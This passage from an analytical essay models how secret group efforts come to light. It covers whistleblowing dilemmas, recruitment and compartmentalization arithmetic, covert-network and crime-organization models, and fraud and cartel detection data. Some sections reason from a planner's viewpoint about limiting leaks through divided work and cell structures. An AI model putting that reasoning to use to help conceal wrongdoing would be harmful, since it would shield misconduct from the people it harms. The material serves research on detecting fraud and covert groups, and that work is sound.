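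The cost of reporting, c, may also depend on what other people do. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, which concerns Britain's National Health Service, models how colleagues decide whether to join a campaign against a whistleblower. Each colleague assumes that one person can't change the outcome. Some would never join, and the others join once they think the campaign is likely enough to succeed. They judge this from signals such as the management's commitment and the whistleblower's protection from outside. Colleagues can therefore join in retaliation because they expect others to, which raises c for anyone thinking of reporting.

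Reporting in larger numbers can also protect the people who report. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a cost of volunteering that falls exponentially as more people volunteer. If that cost starts low enough, a larger group can be more likely to act. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) proposes that a regulator, lawyer or group of trustees hold the names of employees willing to report, and publish them together only once the number of names reaches a threshold. This works only if some employees are committed enough to sign early, the threshold is within reach, and everyone trusts whoever holds the list. The paper leaves open, as an empirical question, whether a larger group protects its members.

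A model of independent leaks fits accidents better, because someone who leaves a document on a train hasn't considered whether a colleague might reveal the secret instead. It also fits people who don't know that anyone else knows the secret, and people who want a reward that only the first informer will receive. Willing participants usually expect to gain from the secret effort, so they aren't waiting for someone else to expose it. The dilemma mainly applies to bystanders, people who declined to join, and helpers who have guessed its purpose.

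This creates a problem for a planner who uses compartmentalization. In the example, ten people who know about one another's suspicions all stay silent with a probability of 46%. If the planner isolates them so well that each believes no one else has noticed, each reports, as a lone witness would. But isolation also leaves each of them with less evidence, so they may be harder to believe.

### The risk of recruiting

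Grimes's model starts after the participants have been recruited. But a planner usually has to ask more people than will join, and each attempt to recruit someone could lead to a report.

Let r be the chance that a person reports being approached. If people decide independently, the chance that A approaches all pass unreported is

(1 − r)^A.

Independent decisions about whether to report are more plausible among people approached for recruitment than among colleagues who have all seen the same thing. People who are approached seldom know who else has been, so they have little reason to suppose that somebody else will report it.

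Suppose a planner needs 50 recruits and one person in four accepts. The planner must then approach about 200 people. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^200, or about 13%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The table varies two of them.

| Share who accept | Approaches for 50 recruits | No report if r = 0.1% | No report if r = 1% | No report if r = 5% |
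|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| One in four | 200 | 82% | 13% | below 0.01% |
| One in ten | 500 | 61% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |

A low acceptance rate raises the risk of exposure because each refusal adds someone who knows the secret but doesn't help. If one in four people accepts and r is 1%, the chance of a report reaches 50% by the 69th approach, when the planner would have about 17 of the 50 recruits. Such an effort would often be exposed before it was fully staffed.

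Recruiting can also be riskier than maintaining the group afterwards. If each of the 50 members had a yearly leak rate of 0.2%, the group's hazard would be 0.1 a year, and the 200 approaches would carry as much risk as twenty years of maintaining the group. A model that starts with the finished group omits the risk from recruiting.

The 13% figure depends on several simplifications. One is that people who accept are as likely to report as people who refuse, since some may accept in order to inform, or may change their minds later. If only the 150 who refuse might report, the chance that nobody reports rises to 22%. If all 200 might report but the authorities believed only half of the reports, the chance of escaping exposure at this stage would be 37%.

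Planners usually ask relatives, old friends and people with a known grievance rather than choosing at random, because these people are more likely to accept and less likely to report. This pool is smaller, however, and may not contain the skills the effort needs. Planners who have asked everyone they trust and still need a metallurgist have to approach someone they trust less, so r may rise as recruitment goes on.

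Nobody knows r in advance, which also affects the odds. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, depending on how offensive people find the plan. The average is still 1%, but the chance that 200 approaches all go unreported rises from 13% to 42%, mostly because of the case in which r is low. A few large efforts that recruited without being reported would therefore be weak evidence that recruiting is usually safe.

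### Dividing the work

A planner can avoid many of these approaches by hiring people without telling them what the work is for. They may still expose it, so a simple model gives them a leak rate of their own. Let p_w be the yearly leak rate of a witting participant and p_u that of an unwitting helper. Then

hazard = p_w × witting participants + p_u × unwitting helpers.

If an effort needs 1,000 people and all of them know its purpose, the hazard is 1,000 × p_w. If only 20 know, the hazard also depends on the leak rate of the 980 helpers who do not, as the table shows. These numbers are again illustrations, not estimates.

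| Helper's leak rate, as a share of a witting participant's | Hazard, as a multiple of p_w | Reduction from telling only 20 | Share of the remaining hazard that comes from helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.8 | 34-fold | 33% |
| 10% | 118 | 8-fold | 83% |
| 50% | 510 | 2-fold | 96% |

If helpers never leaked, the reduction would be 50-fold, in proportion to the number who know. Because there are so many helpers, even a small leak rate among them removes much of this reduction. Once their rate is above about 2% of a witting participant's, helpers account for most of the hazard, and telling still fewer people lowers it only a little. At 10%, halving the number who know from 20 to 10 raises the reduction only from 8.5-fold to 9.2-fold.

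The helpers' leak rate depends on the chance that a helper becomes suspicious and the chance that a suspicious helper tells someone who can act. Keeping helpers ignorant lowers the first chance but may raise the second, because a helper who works out the purpose, unlike a witting participant, has not agreed to it and usually does not stand to gain from it. For example, Machiavelli's Milichus reported his master after working out what the dagger and bandages were for.

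The ratio can therefore be greater than one. Suppose that 5% of unwitting helpers guess the purpose each year and 40% of those report it, which gives a leak rate of 2% a year. If witting participants leak at 0.2% a year, keeping 980 of 1,000 people uninformed makes the hazard almost ten times as high as it would be if all 1,000 were willing recruits. But the planner might never have found 1,000 willing recruits, or might have caused several reports while looking for them. The chance of a report also depends on the secret. A chemist who realizes that the product is a weapon is probably more likely to report it than a baker who realizes that a cake is for a surprise party.

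The sum also treats each helper's suspicions as separate from everyone else's, but two helpers who compare notes may work out something that neither could have alone. Among 980 people there are 479,710 possible pairs, while 98 separate groups of ten have only 4,410 within them. Keeping the groups apart removes most of the opportunities to compare notes, but it also prevents one group from telling another that its part does not fit.

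The models also leave out records. Divided work usually needs written instructions, because helpers who don't know the purpose can't fill in the gaps. It also leaves invoices, pay slips and delivery notes. An investigator can put these documents together years later, even after the people who wrote them have left or died.

The sum also omits detection by outsiders, which dividing the work does little to prevent. Suppose p_w is 0.1% a year and outsiders add a hazard of 0.05 a year. If unwitting helpers leak at 1% of the rate for witting participants, dividing the work cuts the total hazard from 1.05 to about 0.08 a year. This is a 13-fold reduction, compared with 34-fold when outside detection is ignored. Outsiders account for well over half of the remaining hazard.

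Finally, the formula gives a hazard per year, and divided work may take more years. If unwitting helpers leak at half the rate of witting ones, dividing the work halves the yearly hazard. But if mistakes that the helpers don't notice also make the work take twice as long, the total risk of exposure is unchanged. Extra staff also reduce the benefit. If coordinating uninformed people raised the total from 1,000 to 1,500, the 2-fold reduction in yearly hazard would shrink to about 1.3-fold.

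### Who talks to whom

A planner also has to decide which members may communicate. In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) looked for the pattern of links that best balances secrecy against efficiency. They took the number of members as given and considered only networks in which everyone can reach everyone else, directly or through others.

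*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out measures of a network's efficiency and secrecy. Efficiency, I, is the number of pairs of members divided by the total number of steps messages take between them. It equals 1 if everyone talks directly to everyone else and falls as messages pass through more people. Secrecy, S, is the average share of the network that stays hidden after investigators find one member. The best network is the one with the highest product, S × I, which is zero if either measure is zero. The product comes from bargaining theory, with secrecy and efficiency treated as two parties who must reach a fair settlement.

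In the simplest version, investigators are equally likely to find any member, and each of that member's links then comes to light with probability v. The best network turns out to be one of two extremes. In a complete network, everyone talks to everyone. In a star, one person in the centre talks to all the others, who do not talk to one another. From the formulas, the scores are

- complete network: (n − 1)(1 − v)/n
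- star: (n − 2v)/(2n)

The complete network and the star score the same when v is one half, however many members there are. With ten members and v at 0.2, the complete network scores 0.72 and the star 0.48. At 0.8, the complete network drops to 0.18, because finding one person exposes most of the others, while the star scores 0.42.

The star does well here only because its centre is no easier to find than anyone else. In another version, investigators are more likely to find people with many links, and finding someone exposes all of that person's contacts. Finding the centre of a star then exposes everybody. A ten-person star scores 0.29 and a complete network scores zero. A ring, in which each person talks to two neighbours, scores 0.25, and linking each person to the one opposite raises this to 0.32. Lindelauf and his colleagues found that reinforced rings and wheels were best in this version.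 When they measured efficiency by the longest distance between any two members instead of the average, the best networks were small groups that met at a centre, like the sails of a windmill.

The efficiency measure captures part of the difficulty of working with divided knowledge, since people who are many steps apart will find it hard to combine what they know. But it counts every message as equally useful and leaves out which members know the aim. Checkhov could make his corrections in Glasgow only because he knew what the team was trying to measure.

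Evidence on whether real groups arrange themselves this way is mixed. According to the same review, communication within al-Qaeda cells became sparser over a decade of pressure from the authorities. But a study of the groups behind attacks in Madrid and South East Asia found that they became denser as the attacks approached, and didn't seem to reorganize much for secrecy. One explanation is that changing old relationships takes time and effort that people who feel safe would rather spend on the attack. The model may therefore be better at describing what a group under threat would gain from changing than at describing how existing groups are arranged.

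### Who holds information about whom

Lindelauf and his colleagues assumed that members do their part. *How to Organize Crime*, by the economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), instead starts from the problem that criminals can't go to court when a partner cheats. Its solution is for members to give one another information that could hurt the person who gives it.

In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's 2006 draft of the paper, each member has some private information, such as their identity, their whereabouts or incriminating evidence. If Ann reveals hers to Bob, he can punish her whenever she fails to cooperate, but if the authorities catch Bob, they catch Ann too. The members repeatedly choose whether to contribute to a common project. Each contribution raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own, so everyone is tempted to let the others do the work. Baccara and Bar-Isaac looked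 for the arrangement that gives the members the highest total payoff.

Sharing information helps only if the members are moderately patient. Very patient members cooperate without it because they value the future benefits of working together, and very impatient ones cheat even when someone could punish them. Moderately patient members should each confide in at most one other person, because in this model a second confidant adds risk without making the punishment any worse.

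The best way to share information depends on how the authorities detect people. Suppose they watch individuals and catch each with probability α, regardless of what that person does. Ann's disclosure to Bob matters only if they catch Bob and would not otherwise have caught Ann, which has probability α(1 − α). If everyone faces the same α, the best arrangement is either no sharing or separate pairs, in which two people hold information about each other and nobody else.

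A hierarchy may be better if some members are much easier to catch than others. The draft gives an example with four members, in which the group loses 2 for each detection and gains 1 for each person who confides in someone. Ann and Bob each have a one in four chance of detection, while Carl and Dora each have a higher chance, β. If β is at most 7/16, two pairs are best. Above that, Carl and Dora should both confide in Ann or Bob. This ties the most exposed members to the safest ones, but information flows only upwards, so catching Carl reveals nothing about Ann. And since the authorities will probably catch Carl anyway, letting Ann know about him adds little to his risk.

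In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, the authorities should watch everybody equally if that is enough to deter members from sharing any information. Otherwise, they do best to leave one member alone and divide their effort equally among the rest. The others then tend to confide in the person whom nobody is watching. No one can punish that person for shirking, so the group may lose at least one contribution. However, the strategy works only if the authorities can commit to it, because once this hierarchy exists they would do better to go after the person at the top.

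The results change if the authorities look for illegal activity instead of watching individuals. They then cannot directly catch a member who does nothing illegal, so that member can safely hold information about everyone else. In another example with four members, this arrangement brings the group a net gain of 3, compared with 0.5 for two pairs, even though the member at the centre contributes nothing. Pairs are best only when one more contribution is worth a great deal.

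The two models seem to disagree about whether to put someone at the centre, largely because they differ on how easily investigators can find that person. Lindelauf and his colleagues rejected the star when having many contacts makes a person conspicuous, while Baccara and Bar-Isaac favoured a hierarchy when the person at the top can stay inactive and out of sight. A planner who has to give instructions, answer questions and inspect the work is unlikely to be inactive, so the hierarchy result applies better to someone who stores secrets than to someone who runs a complex project. Both models also leave out unwitting helpers. They restrict what members know about one another, but not what members know about the purpose of the work.

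Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that their model explains why terrorist groups tend to form cells, since preparations such as flying lessons are legal, so the police have to watch individuals. The Sicilian Mafia, which the police traditionally pursued through its illegal trades, may have had a protected group at the top. They predict that the Mafia would become less centralized as surveillance of individuals became easier. They note that Sicilian judges convicted 324 connected people in a single trial in the 1980s and that such large trials have since become rarer. They concede that the decline might reflect the judges' choices rather than a change in the Mafia.

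Hierarchies among criminals may also have little to do with secrecy. Leeson and Rogers (2012), in *Organizing Crime*, argue that criminals form them to enforce collusion in trades that newcomers can easily enter. Where entry is harder, criminals gain less from colluding, and it isn't worth giving a boss the power to enrich himself at the others' expense. On this account, a gang could have a boss even if it faced no risk of exposure, so the shape of an organization is weak evidence of how it keeps its secrets.

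## Records and surveys of leaks, whistleblowing and detected wrongdoing

To measure whether the risk of exposure rises with the number of people involved, a researcher would need to know how many people knew of each secret effort, when it came to light, and how many similar efforts never did. None of the large data sets on fraud and cartels contains all three, but they cover far more cases than the three scandals Grimes studied, and some allow an estimate of how much stays hidden.

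### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how alleged frauds at large US companies came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder class-action lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against companies with assets of at least $750 million and excluded dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and some other types of case, which left 216. Nearly all of these were settled without an admission of guilt, so some may have involved negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

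For each case, Dyck and his colleagues read about 800 news articles to find out who started the exposure. It was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. At the energy company Enron, for example, the press called the employee Sherron Watkins the whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

In about a third of the cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. No single group exposed most of the other 152. Employees exposed the largest share, 17%, followed by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, with 14.5%. The researchers inferred most of the short sellers' role from unusually large bets against the company. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13%, auditors 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial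 markets, only 7%.

Dyck and colleagues write that few frauds can happen without the knowledge, and often the support, of several employees. If so, in most of these cases some employees knew about the fraud but did not report it outside the company, and someone else exposed it. The true share of frauds exposed by employees may be higher than 17%, because the researchers could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator.

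They use Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered to explain why employees and industry regulators succeed in exposing fraud. These people come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while an outside lawyer has to look for it. The local knowledge that makes helpers useful to a planner therefore also increases the risk that they will expose the plan. In industries with taller hierarchies, employees were less likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud, possibly because fewer of them could see what the executives were doing. If so, compartmentalization would benefit the planner, but hierarchy was measured for whole industries, not for the companies that committed the frauds.

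### Rewards and reprisals

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Dyck and his colleagues attribute the difference to financial rewards. Under a US law against defrauding the government, a person who brings relevant information can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, and the government pays for much of American health care. Three of the settled cases paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

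Other explanations fit less well. Employees in regulated industries were no more likely to expose fraud in general, and the health-care result held after the researchers allowed for hierarchy. The rewards also did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, since health care had a lower share of frivolous suits than other industries. But the percentages imply that only about twenty of the cases were in health care, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

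A reward paid only to the person who reports also weakens the volunteer's dilemma, because a witness who leaves the reporting to someone else gets no money.

Most employees can expect no such reward. In 37% of the 27 cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower hid their identity (the paper's introduction gives 45%). Of those whose names became known, 82%, which corresponds to 14 of 17 people, said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result. Because the group is so small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 96%.

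The figure may also be a poor guide to what a typical witness would face. Dyck and his colleagues point out that people who speak up are presumably those who expected to suffer least for it, so the penalties for everyone else may be worse. On the other hand, the figure relies on the whistleblowers' own allegations of reprisals. In 29% of the named cases there was a suit for wrongful dismissal, and it is unclear whether the employer dismissed the person for complaining internally or the person went public in revenge for losing the job.

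Some whistleblowers had been close to the fraud themselves. In 35% of the named cases (about six), the employee seems to have wanted to avoid legal liability. These are the study's closest match to the disclosures by participants in Grimes's model.

Auditors were also more likely to lose a client if they exposed its fraud themselves. Half of those who did so lost the client in the same year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Journalists who exposed frauds, by contrast, did better in their careers than colleagues in similar posts. An outsider who can publish has less to fear from the company than someone who depends on it for income, which may be one reason so many exposures come from outside.

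### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

All 216 cases became public, so they have the same bias as Grimes's sample. In a later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of an accounting firm to estimate how many frauds were missing.

Arthur Andersen had audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed US companies. When Enron's accounts came under suspicion in late 2001, the accounts of every other Andersen client did too. These companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons not to inherit a hidden fraud, and journalists and short sellers were looking for similar frauds. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that had started before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

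The method depends on two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common in both groups. Call its frequency f. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients. The share of those companies exposed is then simply f. Among the other companies it is f × d, where d is the chance of detection under normal scrutiny. Dividing the second by the first removes f, which nobody can observe:

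d = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed.

For example, if 10 in 100 former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud but only 3 in 100 other companies were, d would be 30%. The researchers calculated d for four kinds of misconduct and repeated the calculation with smaller companies for three of them.

| Type of misconduct | Cases at large companies | Detected in normal times, large companies | Detected in normal times, smaller companies |
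|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% | not available |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 42% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder suits | 63 | 47% | 29% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 59 | 52% | 64% |

Their best estimate, which combines the first two rows, is that 33% of frauds come to light (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). They prefer these rows because new auditors were especially likely to find bad accounts, so the assumption of complete detection is more realistic there. If scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, the true share is lower. At 80% detection, for instance, the estimate would fall to about 27%.

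If Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, the method would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud. Dyck and his colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign of this. The measure that came closest to a significant difference was corrected accounts, which 16.4% of Andersen's clients and 13.7% of other companies had issued for those years. If that gap was real, the 34% in the table should be about 40%, which would still leave most cases hidden. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the panic had passed, and the difference between the groups had largely disappeared.

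A more serious limitation is that 168 of the 189 cases behind the 33% are corrected accounts, which, according to the paper itself, are not a measure of fraud. The comparison also covers only 25 months, so some frauds that it treats as undetected may have come to light later, although the results for 2004 to 2006 suggest that few did.

After Enron, more people were looking for fraud at Andersen's former clients, and these companies were two to three times as likely as others to be exposed. The frauds had already started, and nothing suggests that more employees had learned of them. This is the best evidence in this section that outside detection can greatly change the risk of exposure while the number of participants stays the same.

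The two columns for large and smaller companies also provide a weak test of whether company size affects exposure. Shareholder suits exposed a larger share of fraud at large companies, but the other two measures show the opposite. Dyck and his colleagues attribute the shareholder-suit result to lawyers pursuing companies with enough money to pay them. None of the measures counts how many people inside the company knew.

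### The yearly chance of catching a cartel

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to fix prices or divide up markets instead of competing. It needs willing participants in several companies, so it is more like the secrets in Grimes's model than a fraud run from one executive's office is.

Authorities want to know the chance of detection because it affects how large fines should be. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026), an application to Peru, explains that a fine should at least equal the illegal profit divided by the chance of detection. If cartels had a one in five chance of being caught, the fine should be at least five times the profit.

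*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) reviews the main estimates of how likely cartels are to be detected. Bryant and Eckard (1991) assumed that cartels form and break down at random at constant rates, so their lifetimes follow an exponential curve. They then estimated the chance of detection from the lifetimes of cartels that the authorities had caught, where mostly short lifetimes would suggest a high chance. They concluded that it was at most 13% to 17% in any year between 1961 and 1988. Combe, Monnier and Legal used the same approach and estimated 12.9% to 13.3% a year for cartels in the European Union between 1969 and 2007.

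At a constant risk of 13% a year, a cartel would have an even chance of lasting five years and a one in four chance of lasting ten. That rate is close to the 0.12 a year implied by Grimes's figures for PRISM and the FBI scandal. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both calculations use only cases that came to light.

Cartels can also end because the members quarrel or the market changes. Suppose that each year 5% of cartels are caught and another 10% collapse undetected. The cartels that are caught will have lasted about as long as if 15% were caught each year, because most of those that would have lasted longer have already collapsed. An estimate of the yearly chance of detection based on their lifetimes would therefore be about 15%, three times the true figure. Ormosi cites evidence that enforcement may be the main reason cartels break down, which would make the error smaller.

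It is unclear whether shorter or longer cartel lifetimes indicate better policing. In Bryant and Eckard's model, short lifetimes are a sign of effective policing. But Harrington and Chang, whose theory Ormosi also describes, argue that better policing can make the cartels that are caught longer-lived, because unstable cartels no longer form. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, Harrington and Wei accept that discovered cartels may not be typical, and put bounds on the resulting bias by modelling discovery separately from the birth and death of cartels.

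Ormosi's method comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist can catch and mark 100, return them, and later catch 80. If 20 of the 80 have marks, about a quarter of the lake's fish are marked, so there are about 400. Ormosi applied a more elaborate version to companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels, some more than once.

His model has two unknowns for each year. One is the chance φ that a company remains in the population that could be caught, and the other is the chance of capture, which is written here as c. Consider a company caught in year 1, missed in year 2, caught in year 3 and missed in year 4. If both chances stay constant, the probability of this record after the first capture is

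φ(1 − c) × φc × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − c)].

The last bracket accounts for the possibilities that the company left the population after year 3, or stayed and avoided capture. With φ at 80% and c at 20%, the expression is about 8.6%. The computer tries different values of φ and c until it finds those that make all the companies' records most likely. The data Ormosi deposited for the published version cover 588 companies from 1985 to 2009.

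Ormosi concludes that less than a fifth of cartels are discovered. His model treats capture as a yearly event, so this result is comparable to the 13% to 17% a year from the earlier studies but hard to compare with the one-third figure for corporate fraud. A cartel with a 20% chance of capture each year would have a two in three chance of being caught within five years.

The method can track detection from year to year and allow for differences between companies, but it relies on companies that the authorities caught at least once. Ormosi notes that those never caught are presumably harder to catch, so his estimate is an upper bound for cartels in general. Davies and Ormosi used simulations to estimate the harm that cartels cause, and concluded that undetected harm is at least twice as large as detected harm.

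None of these estimates shows whether cartels with more members are easier to catch. Ormosi criticizes the earlier models for assuming constant rates and ignoring differences between companies and markets. Those models therefore assign the same chance of detection to a cartel of three companies as to one of thirty. His own unit of analysis is the company rather than the cartel. His model could include the number of members, but his main estimate does not depend on it.

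Participants' incentives seem to affect detection. In 1993 the United States introduced a leniency programme, which lets members of a cartel escape or reduce punishment by confessing. According to Ormosi, Miller found in 2009 that the programme had raised the rate of detection. Like the health-care rewards, it changed the incentive to report without changing the number of people who could report.

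### Fraud by one person and by several

Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members about frauds they have investigated in which people cheated their own employer. The survey records how many people took part in each fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It includes only detected frauds.

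| People taking part | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Larger groups stole much more in the same time. The ACFE suggests that accomplices can get around controls that would stop one person, such as a rule that one employee must approve another's payments. Bigger thefts may also need more people. Among the frauds that investigators caught, those with more accomplices did not run for a noticeably shorter time.

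A lone thief has no accomplice who could talk, so the median of 12 months for one person must come from other kinds of detection. An accomplice adds to that hazard but does not double it. This is why the medians look like evidence against hazard rising in proportion to numbers, which would give six months for two people and four for three.

By a rough calculation, the expected difference would be small. A median of 12 months corresponds to a hazard of about 0.69 a year. If each extra accomplice added 0.05 a year, which is about 200 times the highest leak rate in Grimes's paper, three people would face a hazard of 0.79 and the median would be about ten and a half months.

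A difference of that size could easily fail to show up in the ACFE's figures. Twelve months is also the median for five of the eleven types of fraud in the report and five of the eleven methods of detection, which suggests that many investigators round to a year. The figures are therefore evidence against a very large effect of group size, but they cannot exclude a leak rate of several per cent a year. They also do not show how many groups were never caught. If groups of three were more likely than lone thieves to avoid detection, the groups that were caught could still have lasted just as long as the lone thieves who were caught.

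How long a fraud lasted varied more clearly with the position of the people involved than with their number. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. Senior people can override controls and may supervise the staff who would otherwise report them. They may also commit different kinds of fraud, such as falsifying the company's accounts, which typically took 24 months to detect.

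Accomplices rarely seem to have confessed on their own initiative. Only 16 of the 1,044 cases in the ACFE's table of losses by method of detection were detected through a confession. An accomplice who informed on the others could be counted under tips instead, so the number who exposed their schemes may be higher.

In 84% of the cases, investigators reported at least one warning sign in the main perpetrator's behaviour, most often that the person was living beyond their means. The investigators already knew who was guilty when they described these signs, and plenty of honest employees also spend too much, so the figure does not measure how often such signs would lead a bystander to a fraud.

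### Internal reports and public disclosure

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of the frauds. Customers and suppliers also supplied a substantial number of tips.

Employees played a smaller part in the cases studied by Dyck and his colleagues, exposing 27 of the 216, or about 13%. Dyck and his colleagues looked for whoever first brought a fraud to public attention, and they note that their sample excludes frauds stopped early inside a company. The ACFE study includes those frauds. Its investigators said that after a fraud was discovered, management learned of it in 64% of cases and the media in only 1%. Organizations referred just over half of the cases to the police.

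Most of these frauds therefore ended without a public scandal. A researcher who collected only scandals would miss them, as well as frauds that nobody detected. The secret efforts that become famous may be those in which internal reporting failed, because nobody reported or because the person who received the report was involved or did nothing. The FBI's response to Whitehurst's letters is one example.

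Whether an internal report amounts to exposure depends on who receives it. In the ACFE's survey, whistleblowers who did not use a formal reporting channel most often went to their direct supervisor (32% of cases). That can be enough to stop a junior clerk who is stealing, but if the supervisor's own boss is running the fraud, the report may warn the boss instead.

Organizations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel detected frauds after a median of 11 months, with a median loss of $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without one. Organizations with these channels probably have better controls in other respects too, which would explain part of the difference.

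Neither study measures what share of witnesses report fraud, because both start from frauds that came to light and don't count the employees who saw something and kept quiet. The 82% rate of alleged reprisals covers only people who went public under their own names, so it should not be applied to someone who mentions a suspicious invoice to a manager.

### What the records imply about leak rates

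Together, the two studies by Dyck and his colleagues give a rough estimate of the share of all corporate frauds, detected or not, that employees expose publicly each year. The later paper estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. With about 2,757 such companies in its sample, around 275 would be committing fraud at any time. In the earlier paper, employees were the first to expose 27 frauds in nine years, or three a year. A company committing fraud would therefore have about a 1% chance each year of being publicly exposed by an employee.

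The samples in this calculation do not match exactly, and the 10% estimate has a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Even so, the figure is unlikely to be far above 1% or 2%. It would rise only to about 2% if employees had also secretly been behind every exposure credited to the media. All 216 exposures together amount to a hazard of about 9% a year, so most of the risk of public exposure came from sources other than employees.

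Converting the 1% into a leak rate per person requires knowing how many employees in each company were aware of the fraud. If there were fifty, the rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, close to Grimes's figure for the FBI scandal. If there were five, it would be ten times higher. Both rates are far above the PRISM rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ on which Grimes based his predictions. The rate would fall to that level only if more than 2,500 people in each company had known.

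A planner who takes the PRISM rate as a guide would therefore probably be much too confident about the silence of a small group. But the records do not justify multiplying the higher rate by the number of participants. The frauds in these samples differed in who was in charge, what people risked by reporting and how closely outsiders were watching, and each of these visibly affected exposure. The number of people who knew may also have affected it, but only the ACFE recorded anything close to that number, and its top category is three or more.

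## Experiments on reporting, refusing and working without context

Experimenters decide who gets the chance to act, so they can count the people who notice something wrong and keep quiet, a number missing from the records of fraud and cartels. They can also change the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. But the stakes are small, and nobody who speaks up has to keep working for the person they accused.

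### Volunteering in small and large groups

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that a large group is more likely than a small one to contain nobody who acts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested this in a laboratory with groups of various sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased, contrary to the prediction.

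Goeree and his colleagues explain the result by adding noise to the theory. In the original version, people always choose whatever pays best. In a quantal response model, they only tend to, and they often choose the worse option when the two pay nearly the same. A standard form of the rule is

x = 1 / (1 + e^((c − b(1 − x)^(N−1))/μ)),

where x is the chance that each person volunteers, c the cost of volunteering, b the benefit, N the size of the group and μ the amount of noise. The term b(1 − x)^(N−1) is what volunteering achieves on average, since it makes a difference only if nobody else does it. When μ is close to zero, the rule gives the original equilibrium. When μ is very large, people choose almost at random.

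The table shows the chance that nobody volunteers when the cost is half the benefit. The amount of noise, a fifth of the benefit in the middle column, was chosen arbitrarily for illustration, not estimated from the experiment.

| People in the group | No noise | With noise | Same noise, stakes four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 25% | 31% |
| 5 | 42% | 22% | 35% |
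| 10 | 46% | 15% | 35% |
| 100 | 50% | below 0.1% | 28% |

With noise, each member of a group of 100 still volunteers about 8% of the time, even though somebody else almost certainly will. This minimum works much like the fixed leak rate in Grimes's model, so adding people to a large group makes it less likely that everyone stays silent.

This may not carry over to accusing an employer, because someone who could lose a career has far more at stake than a laboratory subject. The last column shows that if the stakes grow and the noise does not, the chance of silence rises until the group reaches about ten people, and is still 28% with a hundred. However, people's moods and principles may also matter more when the stakes are high, in which case the middle column would remain the better guide. A laboratory game with small payments cannot show which column applies.

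Kopányi-Peuker (2019), in *Yes, I'll do it*, used much larger groups, from three people to about a hundred, and had each subject play only once. In most versions, subjects volunteered more often than the theory predicts. In a large group, even a small excess makes it much less likely that nobody volunteers. If volunteering costs half the benefit, the theory predicts that each member of a group of 100 will volunteer less than 1% of the time, which leaves a 50% chance that nobody does. If each volunteered 5% of the time, that chance would be 0.6%.

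She also tested two levels of cost. The higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, whereas in the theory the ratio of cost to benefit matters at every group size. If reporting worked the same way, harsher penalties for speaking out would deter two or three witnesses more effectively than a crowd. But a slightly smaller payment is very different from dismissal or revenge, so this result is weak evidence about intimidation.

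Individual volunteering also did not fall steadily as group size increased in her experiment, though it should have. Earlier evidence does little to resolve the discrepancy. Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, varied group size in four games that people played once, but *Let George Do It* points out that the payments were hypothetical.

Together, the two more recent experiments are good evidence that a secret does not become safer merely because more people could reveal it. They provide much less evidence about how often anyone would reveal it, because the experimenters explained the problem to their subjects, who knew that others faced the same choice and that one volunteer would be enough. A helper in a secret effort first has to notice that something is wrong, and then has to find someone who will believe it.

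### Paid work with signs of harm

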